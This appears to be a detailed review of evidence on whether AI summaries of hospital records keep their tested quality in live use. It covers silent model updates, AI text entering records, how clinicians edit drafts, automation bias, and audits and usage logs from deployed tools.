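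Abraham and Bucknall examined the public documents and interfaces of nine model providers. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented a way for customers to stay on one version. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that it was serving the model described in its evaluation reports. From May 2024, DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions. It recorded the upgrades in its change log, but a hospital that had tested "deepseek-chat" before an upgrade and didn't read the log would have been relying on results for a different model.

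The study measured disclosure, so it can't show how often quality changed, and a hospital's contract may require notice that the public doesn't get. Updates will often improve quality, but *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes, citing earlier research, that a new version can do worse on individual cases even when its average score rises. If an update corrects eight drafts in 100 and introduces errors into three others, the score rises by five points, but one of those three may now omit a lung nodule. Silent updates are well documented for AI services in general, but harm to hospital summaries from such an update is so far only plausible.

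### Raters who never met the patient

Raters in a retrospective test usually have only the notes, so they can't judge what a physician learned at the bedside. *VeriFact* (2025), which checked hospital courses against patients' records, acknowledges the same problem.

After release, the rater may be the doctor who treated the patient. Mrs Hall's doctor will notice that the draft leaves out her request to avoid a particular nursing home, even if nobody recorded the request. The same draft could get a 4 from a rater who never met her and a 3 from her own doctor. The lower live score would be more accurate, and it wouldn't mean that the tool had deteriorated.

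Reviewers who don't know the patient may also overlook errors involving information that is in the notes. Small and colleagues gave residents ten minutes with each unfamiliar record, and Subramanian and Rosner suspect that this limited the residents' ability to spot subtle mistakes. A treating doctor can draw on memory of the patient but may have even less time.

A change of raters can change the scores, even if all the raters have the same information. In Golchini and colleagues' study, reviewers typically differed in strictness by 0.65 to 0.80 points on the five-point scale, while the model led the physicians by 0.43 to 0.78 points. A hospital that replaces a strict panel with a lenient one could therefore see scores rise by as much as the model's largest lead, even if the summaries are no better.

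### AI text in the record

Once a hospital uses AI to write notes, later summaries are partly based on AI text. Suppose an AI-drafted progress note lists "possible heart failure" for Mrs Hall, although no doctor suspected it, and a busy doctor signs the note. Two days later, the model that drafts her discharge summary includes the phrase as a doctor's opinion. Her family doctor then orders a heart scan.

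Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested this kind of contamination on 300 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, a research database that predates AI-written notes. They had a model summarise the notes so far at several points in each stay and added the summaries to the record. A second model then wrote the hospital course from the full record. For comparison, they added the same amount of copied human text or standard template text at the same points.

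When AI summaries made up half the record, an automated judge rated the accuracy of the resulting hospital courses 0.43 to 0.47 points lower, on a five-point scale, than when the padding was template text or copied snippets. The effect is modest, about half the normal variation between repeated runs on one record, but similarity to the physicians' own hospital courses fell for all seven models tested as readers of the record. Having AI reword the copied human notes did no measurable harm, so the problem seems to be the summaries' content rather than their style.

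In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues added an unsupported "possible" diagnosis to a note. It reappeared in 24.6% of the hospital courses if it often occurs with the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% if it doesn't. The rates fell to about 10% and 8% when a different model wrote the insertions, which were shorter. The second model almost never turned a possible diagnosis into a confirmed one. Standard quality scores barely changed with the additions, so a hospital that watched only its average score would probably miss them.

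A clinician on the team reviewed 24 cases and thought only 14 of the inserted diagnoses were truly unsupported. Seven of those 14 carried over into the hospital course, and the clinician judged five of the seven likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

This evidence comes from an experiment on summaries, which some of the other causes lack, but the contamination was artificial and went through only one round. In a real hospital, doctors may delete a wrong diagnosis before it spreads, or the text may pass through many notes. Retrospective tests provide little evidence either way. The stays in Williams and colleagues' study date from 2019 to 2022, before hospitals had these tools, so the records are cleaner than those the model will summarize a few years after release.

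### Whether decay is inevitable

Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, argue against assuming that live quality starts below the test score and keeps falling. Developers trained each older prediction model for one task on a limited set of patients. The model fitted those patients best, so its performance fell as the population changed.

A general language model isn't trained to summarise stays at one hospital in one year, so the usual reason to expect decay, that patients come to differ from those the model was trained on, doesn't apply. Kellogg and colleagues still expect such a model to behave differently from one population to another, in ways that are hard to predict. They propose monitoring abilities such as summarisation across all the tools that share them.

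Epic's sepsis model is the standard cautionary example from the older generation of clinical AI. External validations, the best known from 2021, gave AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92 for the model's successor across four US health systems, but still found large differences between institutions.

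Kellogg and colleagues' argument is sound for the model alone, though it is conceptual and includes no measurements. But a hospital tool has other parts, which developers fit to local data. The London developers refined their instructions on local cases, and Golchini and colleagues supplied examples from similar patients at the same hospital. If doctors change how they write notes, or another hospital buys the tool, that fit may weaken much as an older model's would. Kellogg and colleagues partly accept this point, saying that overfitting has moved from training to prompts, context and workflow.

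The claim that older models always degrade also overstates their contrast with newer ones. When researchers used finished data, the Michigan model ranked patients no worse after a year. Its risk estimates did become less accurate, mostly because time had passed and not because of the live feed. One model over one year can't refute a general rule, but the result suggests that decay needs to be measured in both older and newer models.

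Live quality can also change while the model stays the same. In the case-mix example, if long stays rise from 30% to 40% of live use, overall quality drops from 89% to 87%, even though the tool performs exactly as before for each kind of patient.

### Assumptions that a test cannot check

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap between test and live results to two types of assumption that test designers leave unstated. Task assumptions are that the test's material and interaction resemble those in live use, which a hospital can check by collecting live examples. Outcome assumptions are that the test's measure tracks what people go on to do or what happens to the patient, and no set of test cases can establish that.

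Raman and colleagues' main example is a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong in a medical scenario. Given complete descriptions by doctors, the models named the right condition 95% of the time. Accuracy fell to 83% with descriptions by members of the public and to 64% in back-and-forth conversation. When people decided for themselves with a model's help, they were right only 34% of the time, no better than people without one. Raman and colleagues attribute the first 31 points of the drop to task assumptions and the remaining 30 to outcome assumptions, and conclude that better benchmarks could close only about half of the gap.

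The even split is less certain than it looks. The 30 points are the remainder after subtraction, so they include the effect of any cause that nobody measured. The same trial also measured accuracy on what the person should do next, such as stay at home or go to hospital, and this fell only from 56% to 44%. Raman and colleagues warn that the figures come from one study and may not generalise.

That trial's findings are even harder to apply to hospital summaries, because members of the public can't easily tell a good diagnosis from a bad one, while the doctor who signs a summary has usually treated the patient. The doctor's edits could therefore narrow the gap or even reverse it, although clinicians also miss errors.

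A hospital can address unrepresentative patients, late notes and poor retrieval by testing summaries on long stays and unfinished records with the live search software, but such a test can't show whether doctors will correct the drafts they approve, or whether better-rated summaries lead to better care. Raman and colleagues cite a study by Abaluck and colleagues in which health workers liked notes written with a language model's help, but the help did not improve their choice of which patients to test for conditions such as malaria. Most evaluations of AI summaries rely on the same kind of favourable opinion.

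Raman and colleagues define outcome assumptions as those that need outside data, so the claim that benchmarks can't settle them is to some extent true by definition. The framework also doesn't cover silent updates, which replace the model after the test, because it compares one fixed model in two settings.

They are also too optimistic in answering the objection about cost when they say that checking task assumptions takes only a few live samples. That may be enough to notice a fall from 95% to 64%. But to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 95% to 89% in the case-mix example, a hospital would need ratings of roughly 130 live drafts, even if it knew the 95% exactly.

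## Experiments on how clinicians edit and check AI drafts

The retrospective comparisons rated unedited drafts, but a patient's family doctor reads the signed summary. A few experiments have tested the step in between by giving clinicians AI text to edit or use.

### Editing under time limits

Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, studied 100 general medicine stays at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. A tool built into Epic's record system drafted a hospital course for each stay. Ten resident physicians edited these drafts and the hospital courses that physicians had written for the same patients. The residents had ten minutes to read each patient's record and three minutes to improve each text, and they did not know whether a physician or the tool had written it.

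The team measured editing by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. The percentage edited is this distance divided by the length of the longer text. The residents changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. The absolute counts were closer, averaging 617 and 782 characters, and their difference was not statistically significant.

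Eight senior hospital physicians then compared the edited texts in pairs, again without knowing their origin. They found no overall difference in quality. The AI versions were more complete but contained more confabulations, the study's term for hallucinations and other false entries. The reviewers saw no difference in confabulations in 129 of 200 comparisons, favoured the physician's version in 52, and favoured the AI version in 19. Most of the 52 preferences for the physician's version were slight.

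Small and colleagues conclude that the AI drafts were better to begin with, because they needed less editing. The residents added fewer characters to the AI drafts (197, against 359 for the physicians' texts), which fits the reviewers' view that the AI versions were more complete. But smooth prose may also have given the residents less reason to check, so they may have missed some edits that the drafts needed.

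The study can't show how many confabulations the residents removed, because the reviewers saw only edited texts. Small and colleagues suggest that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more errors than they do now. The residents may also have been equally careful with both kinds of text, with the AI drafts having more errors at the start. The physicians' versions came from people who had treated the patients, and at UCSF unedited AI narratives had more inaccuracies than physicians' narratives.

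Some of the errors came from a workaround that newer models don't need. The notes from a whole stay were too long for the models of the time, so the tool summarised each note, combined the results into daily summaries, and then summarised the changes from one day to the next. This often put events in the wrong order. A current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but it's unclear how well a hurried doctor would notice the ones that remain.

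### The ten-minute limit

Subramanian and Rosner objected that ten minutes with an unfamiliar patient's record may not be enough to spot subtle errors. Small and colleagues accept that their limits may have inflated the number of missed errors.

The objection is reasonable, but the limits applied to both the AI drafts and the physicians' texts, so they can't explain the difference on their own. They could have widened it, though, because if the AI drafts started with more errors, extra checking time would have removed more errors from them than from the physicians' texts.

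It is also unclear whether a ward doctor would do much better. Mrs Hall's doctor would probably delete the cardiology appointment at once, having never booked one. But the doctor took over on Thursday, two days after Mrs Hall's creatinine peaked, so checking the figure would mean searching the record as the residents did. With several other patients to discharge, the doctor might not spend ten minutes on it. The experiment probably underestimates how well doctors catch errors about events they witnessed, and may overestimate how well they catch other errors.

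According to *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* in Becker's Hospital Review, the hospital has since linked every fact in its AI summaries to the note it came from. The links should make false statements quicker to check, but they won't help clinicians notice a lung nodule the summary leaves out, because an omitted finding has no link. NYU Langone also planned a randomised trial to compare note quality and the time spent on notes between clinicians with and without the tool.

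### Raw and edited drafts compared

An experiment in Seoul did include ratings of the unedited drafts. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases in a simulated record system. After an hour's break, they edited AI drafts for the same cases in a different order. This produced 300 notes typed without AI help and 300 edited drafts. Three other emergency physicians rated all of these and the 50 unedited drafts. They saw each unedited draft six times, once for each physician who had edited it.

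| Average rating out of 5 | Handwritten note | Raw AI draft | Edited AI draft |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

Median writing time fell from 69.5 to 32.0 seconds. Part of that reduction may come from familiarity with the case, because every physician had written a note for it by hand before seeing the AI draft.

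Half a minute of editing made the notes more concise but slightly less complete and less correct. Doctors who shorten a note will sometimes cut something a rater wanted to keep, which would explain the loss of completeness. The fall in correctness would be more worrying, but it was only 0.07 points, and the raters agreed less on correctness than on anything else. When Song and colleagues counted only the first time each rater saw a case, conciseness was the only significant difference between raw and edited drafts.

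The physicians were also working from past cases, so they couldn't add anything they had learned from the patient.

Song and colleagues also audited the 50 drafts for errors and found one confabulation, a description of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, but the least experienced left it in. Six drafts had omissions. The physicians had left out the same items in 21 of their 36 handwritten notes for those cases. The researchers took this as a sign that the items were not very important. They may be right, but at UCSF nearly all the most dangerous errors were omissions, in both the physicians' narratives and the model's. The audit did not check whether the physicians added the missing items when they edited.

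### Errors that doctors catch and miss

In both experiments, clinicians edited notes about patients who had already gone home, but a randomised trial in a paediatric emergency department tested editing during live care. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports that researchers assigned 153 children to discharge documents either assembled from standard templates or drafted by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

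Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly. The samples are small, but the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (roughly 61% to 93% for the additions and 13% to 48% for the abbreviations), so the clinicians almost certainly caught unsupported additions more often than wrongly expanded abbreviations.

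A likely reason is that a doctor who has just seen the patient can reject a treatment the child never had from memory, whereas a wrongly expanded abbreviation replaces something that really is in the record and often sounds plausible. In Mrs Hall's notes, "RA" could mean room air (she was breathing without extra oxygen) or rheumatoid arthritis. A doctor skimming a list of a 71-year-old's conditions could easily miss that the arthritis was an error.

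None of the 117 final records contained a discrepancy that reviewers rated as seriously consequential, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harm. If 5% of AI-drafted records had such a discrepancy, a sample of 58 would still contain none about one time in twenty. The trial's main outcome, how well families understood the discharge information, was practically the same in both groups. About a quarter of the children who entered the trial were not in the analysis, which makes that comparison less reliable.

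Other research suggests that doctors are fairly good at removing details that an AI made up. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), primary care physicians reviewed notes from g-AMIE, an AI system that interviews patients, and consistently corrected its confabulations. An independent panel found no significant improvement in the quality of care, including the diagnoses and treatment plans, between the unedited and edited notes. The edits may have fixed problems that the panel didn't measure, or the confabulations may have had little effect on the plans.

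Human review has worked much better in some related tasks. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people checked notes produced by speech recognition. In *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials*, clinicians who corrected AI drafts of patient leaflets produced texts as accurate as those written entirely by clinicians, and took 5.1 minutes per text instead of 18.5.

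The text produced in both tasks is easier to check than a summary of a hospital course. A misheard word often makes its sentence nonsensical, and an expert can check a leaflet about jaw disorders from general knowledge. To check Mrs Hall's creatinine, a doctor has to find the right value in a week of results.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is one possible explanation when doctors accept a wrong statement they could have checked. Researchers first described it in aviation. It can involve inattention, but the machine's answer can also change how people judge evidence in front of them.

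*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers.

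Those radiologists had the images in front of them and still followed the false suggestions. The effect may be smaller for summaries, because the experiment deliberately built up trust and then gave wrong advice in 30% of cases. Fluent text could make the bias worse, but the review found no study that tested this directly. In Seoul, the physician who kept the invented splint was the least experienced of the six, which fits the mammogram results, although one error by one physician is weak evidence.

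The residents in the NYU experiment did not know which texts were AI-generated, so unless they recognised the style, they can't have deferred to a machine as the radiologists did. The experiment is often cited as evidence of automation bias, and Small himself has warned that AI text can convince clinicians it is correct, but lack of time would also explain the errors the residents left. To separate these explanations, researchers could put the same error into texts labelled as AI-written and texts labelled as physician-written, and see whether the label changes how often doctors catch it.

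Surveys leave the same ambiguity. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians who used generative AI for documentation reported checking about 70% of the generated text on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had seen errors before checked more. Some of those who checked less may have been complacent, while others may have learned which passages needed checking. The paediatric trial suggests that even clinicians who use experience to decide where to look could miss a whole class of errors.

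### Answering questions from a chart summary

Clinicians may read a chart summary and make a decision without editing it. In those cases, researchers have to test how clinicians use the summary.

In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (2025), Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues asked eight physicians 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. The physicians had the full record for every patient and also had an AI summary for about half of the patients. Because people get faster with practice, the researchers alternated between cases with and without a summary and varied the order of the patients. The physicians averaged 12.5 minutes on their first case and 8.6 on their last.

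The physicians averaged 9.45 minutes per patient with the summary and 10.30 without it. They answered 86.7% of the questions correctly with it and 88.1% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and with so few physicians and patients the study could easily have missed a modest benefit or a modest loss of accuracy. Seven of the eight physicians nevertheless said the summaries would save them time.

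Physicians who relied more on the summary finished faster. But they chose when to use it, so they may have relied on it most for patients whose questions were easiest.

When a summary was available, the physicians relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions. They did so for 82.7% of questions about heart procedures but only 27.6% of those about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, the class of drugs that includes lisinopril. This looks like sensible caution, since missing a reason to avoid a drug could hurt a patient. The similar accuracy is reassuring about these particular summaries, but learning how the physicians would handle a seriously wrong one would take a test with known errors, like the one with the mammograms.

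### What an edit count measures

Edit counts are attractive for monitoring because software can easily compute them for every signed summary, but they give every character the same weight. Mrs Hall's draft has 293 characters. Correcting her creatinine from 1.2 to 2.1 takes two substitutions, or 0.7% of the text. Deleting "on Friday" and a space takes ten deletions, although the date was correct. A doctor who corrects the creatinine and deletes the invented cardiology appointment has changed 44 characters, or 15% of the draft, but the summary still doesn't mention the nodule.

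Small and colleagues also estimated how much editing changed the meaning, using a language model that represents each text as a list of numbers. By this measure, editing changed the AI text by 2.4% and the physicians' text by 4.9%. The measure is less sensitive to wording than a character count, but a wrong lab value makes little difference to a document's overall meaning, even when it matters a lot to the patient.

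Studies of AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded consultations, show what clinicians change. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) classified 713 edited passages from 200 notes. Of these passages, 40% involved tests and orders, 30% symptoms and 27% medicines. Only 4.5% involved expanding or shortening an abbreviation. The abbreviations in the drafts may have needed little correction, but the paediatric trial makes it hard to rule out that clinicians didn't notice the mistakes.

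Very small edits can be important. Guo and colleagues give the example of a clinician changing "due to" to "likely due to", which adds seven characters and turns a conclusion into a suspicion. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced AI wording, they added such hedges more often than they removed them.

An edit doesn't always mean that the model made a mistake. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined 30,000 encounters documented with a commercial AI scribe. They estimate that in over 45% of the edited notes, the clinician had added something that the model's input did not support, though it may well have been true. Models trained on simulated edits of this kind produced more unsupported statements.

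The edit count also depends on who is editing. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), 28 of 207 clinicians were heavy editors, who on average removed about eight times as many everyday terms as moderate editors. If a few heavy editors join a ward, its edit count will rise even if the drafts are no worse. A sudden change after a software update is more useful if the same clinicians are editing, because it gives a reason to read some of the drafts.

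To estimate the quality of signed summaries, a hospital needs to know three things:

errors in the signed text = d × (1 − c) + a

Here d is the number of errors in the drafts, c is the share of those errors that clinicians remove, and a is the number they add. In the paediatric trial, the drafts contained 44 errors of the two reported types (d = 44). Doctors removed 24 of them (c = 24/44, or 55%), which left 20, not counting any errors the doctors introduced. Counting edits does not measure d, c or a. A log showing that clinicians had edited 48 of 58 drafts would have looked like evidence of careful review, even though these 20 errors remained.

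Whether review turns a draft into a good summary therefore depends on the type of error. Doctors remove many false statements, especially about events they remember, but they often miss plausible ones. There is little evidence on how often they add missing information. Editing seldom seems to make a draft much worse, though in Seoul it made drafts slightly less complete.

It is less clear whether the signed text is better than what doctors would write alone. In Seoul, edited AI notes scored higher for correctness than notes written without AI, but at NYU, edited AI texts had more confabulations than edited physician-written texts. One difference is that the Seoul physicians wrote from the record alone, whereas the physicians who wrote the NYU originals had treated the patients. The Seoul study may therefore underestimate how well doctors write alone, and the NYU study may underestimate how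 well they write with AI, because its editors had not treated the patients. In a fairer test, treating doctors would write some summaries alone and edit AI drafts for others, and reviewers would rate the drafts and all the signed versions.

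## Audits and usage logs from tools in routine use

Once a hospital releases an AI tool, the software keeps a usage log of who opened the tool, what they asked and whether they clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Staff can also audit the tool by checking a sample of its output against patients' records. Logs and audits cover whichever patients came in, with their records as they were that day, including any gaps, so they can reveal problems that a test on past records would miss.

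### Epic's inpatient summary tool

Bodanki, Capone and colleagues audited IP Insights, Epic's tool for summarising inpatient records, across a seven-hospital system. They collected 706 summaries from 445 encounters, according to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026). AMIA's conference abstract *From Flood to Focus* (2026) describes how another health system, Inova, introduced the tool to speed up chart review. As with other chart summaries, nobody has to sign the summaries it produces.

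The team built a detector, an AI agent that splits a summary into single facts and checks each one. For example, it would split "She went home on Friday with antibiotic tablets" into at least two facts, the day and the tablets. The team developed the detector on 30 summaries, validated it on five others and ran it on the remaining 671. Those contained 40,452 facts, about 60 per summary, and the detector flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinated, about seven per summary.

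Five summaries are weak evidence that the detector is reliable. Physicians agreed with it on all but nine of the 295 facts in those summaries (96.95%). Assuming the same pattern held throughout, the true rate would be about 9% if all nine disagreements were false alarms and almost 15% if all nine were misses. Five patients also can't represent seven hospitals, and the detector may do worse on intensive care records or specialists' abbreviations.

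A program flagged nearly one in eight of the AI's facts as hallucinated, and physicians checked that program on only a handful of cases. This is too little evidence for Yesil Science's conclusion that the AI fabricated that many. The rate also doesn't measure harm, because an invented cardiology appointment and an invented drug allergy would each count once.

On average, the tool drew on 5.8% of the available notes. A low percentage isn't necessarily bad, though Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking. A patient with a long history may have 300 notes, many of them years old or largely copied from the day before. At 5.8%, a tool would read about 17 of them, which could cover a short stay if they were well chosen. The London developers left out most nursing notes on purpose. But the tool could skip the one report that mentions a lung nodule, and the 11.79% figure doesn't include omissions.

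In 385 cases, the audit team could also compare a summary with a regenerated version. Retrospective comparisons usually omit this check because they rate one summary per patient. Only 32.7% of the pairs were identical word for word, and 37.9% had the same meaning. Of the roughly 259 pairs with different wording, only about 20 had the same meaning.

Some of that variation may be appropriate, since a summary should change when new notes arrive. A strict comparison might also count two summaries as different because one left out a minor fact. But language models usually generate text partly at random, so two doctors who request a summary of the same record an hour apart may read different facts. Testing one draft per patient would miss this difference.

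The team also surveyed clinicians, and 97.8% found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little verification, and 45.3% expected it to make them more efficient. There were about seven flagged facts per summary, so the clinicians who felt comfortable seem a bigger worry than the low level of trust, which Yesil Science treats as a failing of the tool.

### A hospital assistant in Brussels

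At Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, clinicians can ask a chat assistant inside the EHR about a patient. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a one-month pilot in which 28 senior physicians held 482 conversations with the assistant. The hospital then opened the assistant to physicians, nurses and students. From May to October 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations, and 561 of them used it at least once a week.

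The logs show what people used it for:

| Share of conversations | Pilot | Routine use |
|---|---:|---:|
| Finding specific information | 29.2% | 36.8% |
| Summarisation | 29.5% | 26.5% |
| Writing notes | 15.1% | 20.7% |
| Diagnosis or decision support | 25.1% | 11.0% |

A language model sorted the conversations, and the last category had a slightly different name in each period, so small differences between periods mean little. But the fall in diagnostic questions is too large to dismiss. The pilot physicians were volunteers, many curious about the technology, and they may have tested it on hard cases. An average quality score from the pilot would have given diagnosis about twice the weight it had in routine use.

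Live use also exposed a fault in the connection to the record. One pilot physician noticed that the assistant seemed to have imaging reports but no pathology reports. The team traced one omission to pathology results that their data interface had not indexed correctly. A hand-assembled test set would probably have hidden this fault.

The assistant also reads at most 20 of the hospital's own documents per question and stops at 50,000 characters. The records of someone with years of cancer treatment could easily exceed those limits. One physician called the system amazing but complained that it couldn't see the patient's oncology history, though the document limit may not have been the cause.

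Physicians reported only one hallucination during the pilot. The assistant wrote that a patient was being considered for palliative care, which was not in the notes. The physician who reported this added that the statement was true. A detector like the one in the Epic audit would have flagged the statement as an error.

### Who gives a thumbs-up

Users rated few of the answers, so the one reported hallucination may not have been the only one. Pilot physicians rated 47 of 815 answers (5.8%). In routine use, the hospital received 190 ratings, covering fewer than 1% of answers. Griot and colleagues think the pilot volunteers rated a larger share partly because they knew they were in a study. They add that busy clinicians have little reason to rate an answer that is merely good enough.

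The share of positive ratings was 53% in the pilot and 47% afterwards. This difference is not clear evidence of a decline. With only 47 pilot ratings, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 16 points in either direction, and the people giving the ratings had also changed.

Even a single rating can mislead. One physician in the pilot gave an answer a thumbs-up but commented that it had misreported an eye-muscle operation, so a dashboard that counted only thumbs would have recorded the answer as a success.

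The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that Unell and colleagues collected also depended heavily on the rater's job. After removing follow-up questions and incomplete entries, the team had 878 ratings, a third of them negative. Residents gave only 21 of them and registered nurses gave 189. Nurse practitioners gave a thumbs-down to 17% of the answers they rated, while patient flow coordinators, who manage beds and transfers, did so for 69%.

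In cardiology, physicians rejected nine of ten answers, while nurse practitioners rejected one of 40. One physician called a timeline "the worst example I've seen of false information being presented". Unell and colleagues suggest that physicians expect more detail, while a general summary may be enough for a nurse practitioner's work. The nurse practitioners may also have asked easier questions, or missed errors that a cardiologist would catch. Nobody checked the answers against the records, so it is unclear which of these explanations account for the difference.

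The team then trained a model to predict, before the system answered, whether the user would reject the answer. Over 19 weeks of later data, its AUROC was 0.719, meaning it ranked a rejected answer as riskier than an accepted one about 72% of the time. The AUROC was 0.715 with only the user's job, the department and the language model as inputs, and 0.618 with only the text of the question.

Knowing who was asking and which model would answer was therefore more useful than knowing the question. If the share of negative ratings rises, a hospital should check whether more coordinators have started using the tool before attributing the rise to the model. A fall in negative ratings calls for similar caution. Users rejected 47% of the rated answers from GPT-4o-mini and 26% of those from the newer GPT-4.1-mini. The newer model may well be better, but the two models may also have had different users.

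### A random sample from Kenyan clinics

Reviewing a random sample avoids relying on the users who choose to click. For example, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) studied a tool at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya that advised on diagnosis and treatment instead of summarising. When a clinician pressed a button, GPT-4o read the visit notes and returned advice. Clinicians used it in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024.

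The team drew a random sample of consultations in which the clinician had asked for the most detailed form of advice. Trained Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 of them. They judged that 99% of the answers wholly or mostly agreed with local guidelines, but that 7.8% contained actively harmful advice.

These results are compatible because an answer several paragraphs long can mostly follow the guidelines and still recommend the wrong drug. Only 14 answers failed the guideline question, so at least 101 of the 115 harmful answers passed it, and a clinic that monitored only guideline agreement would have missed them.

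The reviewers also compared the clinicians' notes before and after the advice, which isn't possible in a test on past records. Clinicians made no changes in 62% of the consultations. They appeared to follow the harmful advice, fully or in part, in 67 of the 115 cases (58%), but acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice.

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful guidance, but this finding may overstate the tool's influence. The team re-examined the harmful answers that reviewers had classed as major concerns and found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already entered. Such advice fails as a safety check, but a clinician who then gives the treatment was going to give it anyway, and would still count as having followed harmful advice.

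The harm ratings also depended on the reviewers, one of whom accounted for ten of the 37 major concerns. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice.

Hallucinations appeared in 3.4% of the answers, and at least 14 of the 50 involved a drug name or abbreviation that the model had misread. The model read "FGC" (fair general condition) as female genital circumcision. Most clinicians would notice that error, but doctors in the paediatric trial missed most wrongly expanded abbreviations.

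The sample had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether the tool helped or harmed patients. A later randomised trial at 16 Kenyan primary care clinics compared care with and without the tool. Clinicians with the tool made better decisions and wrote better notes, but ReachMD reports no statistically significant difference in short-term outcomes: among more than 9,600 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it.

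### Live tools without live results

Some tools are in live use but have only retrospective results. Rauf and Papay (2026), in *Medical Summarization in Practice*, describe a system that drafts discharge summaries in an ongoing pilot at a German hospital, where clinicians can use, edit or rewrite the drafts. But the published measurements come from the records of 31 past patients and don't cover how often clinicians used the live drafts, what they changed, or how good those drafts were.

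The offline tests were still useful. Three clinicians rated drafts that the same model wrote from four differently formatted versions of each record. Drafts from plain text averaged 2.61 out of 5, and those from JSON, a format that labels each item, averaged 3.02. The gap was much wider for long stays, where the averages were 2.15 and 3.21. A clinician's review also found that the system often failed to give correct follow-up steps, and invented some, because the source data didn't include them. The live system presumably has the same problem if it uses the same data.

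Rauf and Papay also had the system write ten drafts for each of five patients and found minimal variation between them. This does not necessarily contradict the Epic result, because the two teams measured different things. Rauf and Papay used BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts using numerical representations of their meaning, and the drafts typically scored above 0.90 against one another.

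That result is less impressive than it sounds, because drafts generated from JSON averaged 0.875 for similarity to the hospital's real discharge letters, yet clinicians rated those drafts only 3 out of 5. A wrong creatinine value would barely change the similarity score, as with the measure of meaning in the NYU experiment. The Epic audit set a much higher standard by checking whether two summaries had the same meaning.

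Hospitals seldom publish how they monitor a tool after release. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight.

Yesil's conclusion that oversight vanishes when the software goes live doesn't follow from the review, because many research articles cover only the period up to or soon after launch. A hospital could monitor a tool for years without mentioning it in one. Twelve studies is also a small sample, and they cover clinical AI in general, not just summaries. The review does show that studies of this kind provide little evidence of lasting quality.

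There are exceptions. The Brussels team meets monthly to review incidents, but only those that users report. DIHI (2026), Duke's health innovation institute in North Carolina, reports on a tool that writes a discharge note about patients' social needs, such as housing. The tool produced notes for 13,491 hospital stays after its launch in November 2025. Over the first six months, clinicians' quality scores for the notes averaged above 4.75 out of 5 in every domain.

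These are the continuing clinician scores that the review found missing, and they are very high. Their strength as evidence depends on how many notes clinicians graded and who chose those notes. An average can also hide bad notes. If one note in 17 scored 1 and the rest scored 5, the average would still be above 4.75.

### Why a live error rate can't show a decline

These figures don't show whether any summary tool got worse after release. To show a change, a hospital needs the same measurement from before and after release, and the published audits have no matching earlier measurement.

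The error counts from the Epic audit and the retrospective UCSF comparison are not directly comparable, because the studies covered different tools with different tasks and the Epic count came from an automated detector. That detector flagged about seven facts per summary. In the UCSF comparison, GPT-4 Turbo's narratives averaged 1.16 false statements each, counting hallucinations and inaccuracies together, so the Epic figure is about six times as high.

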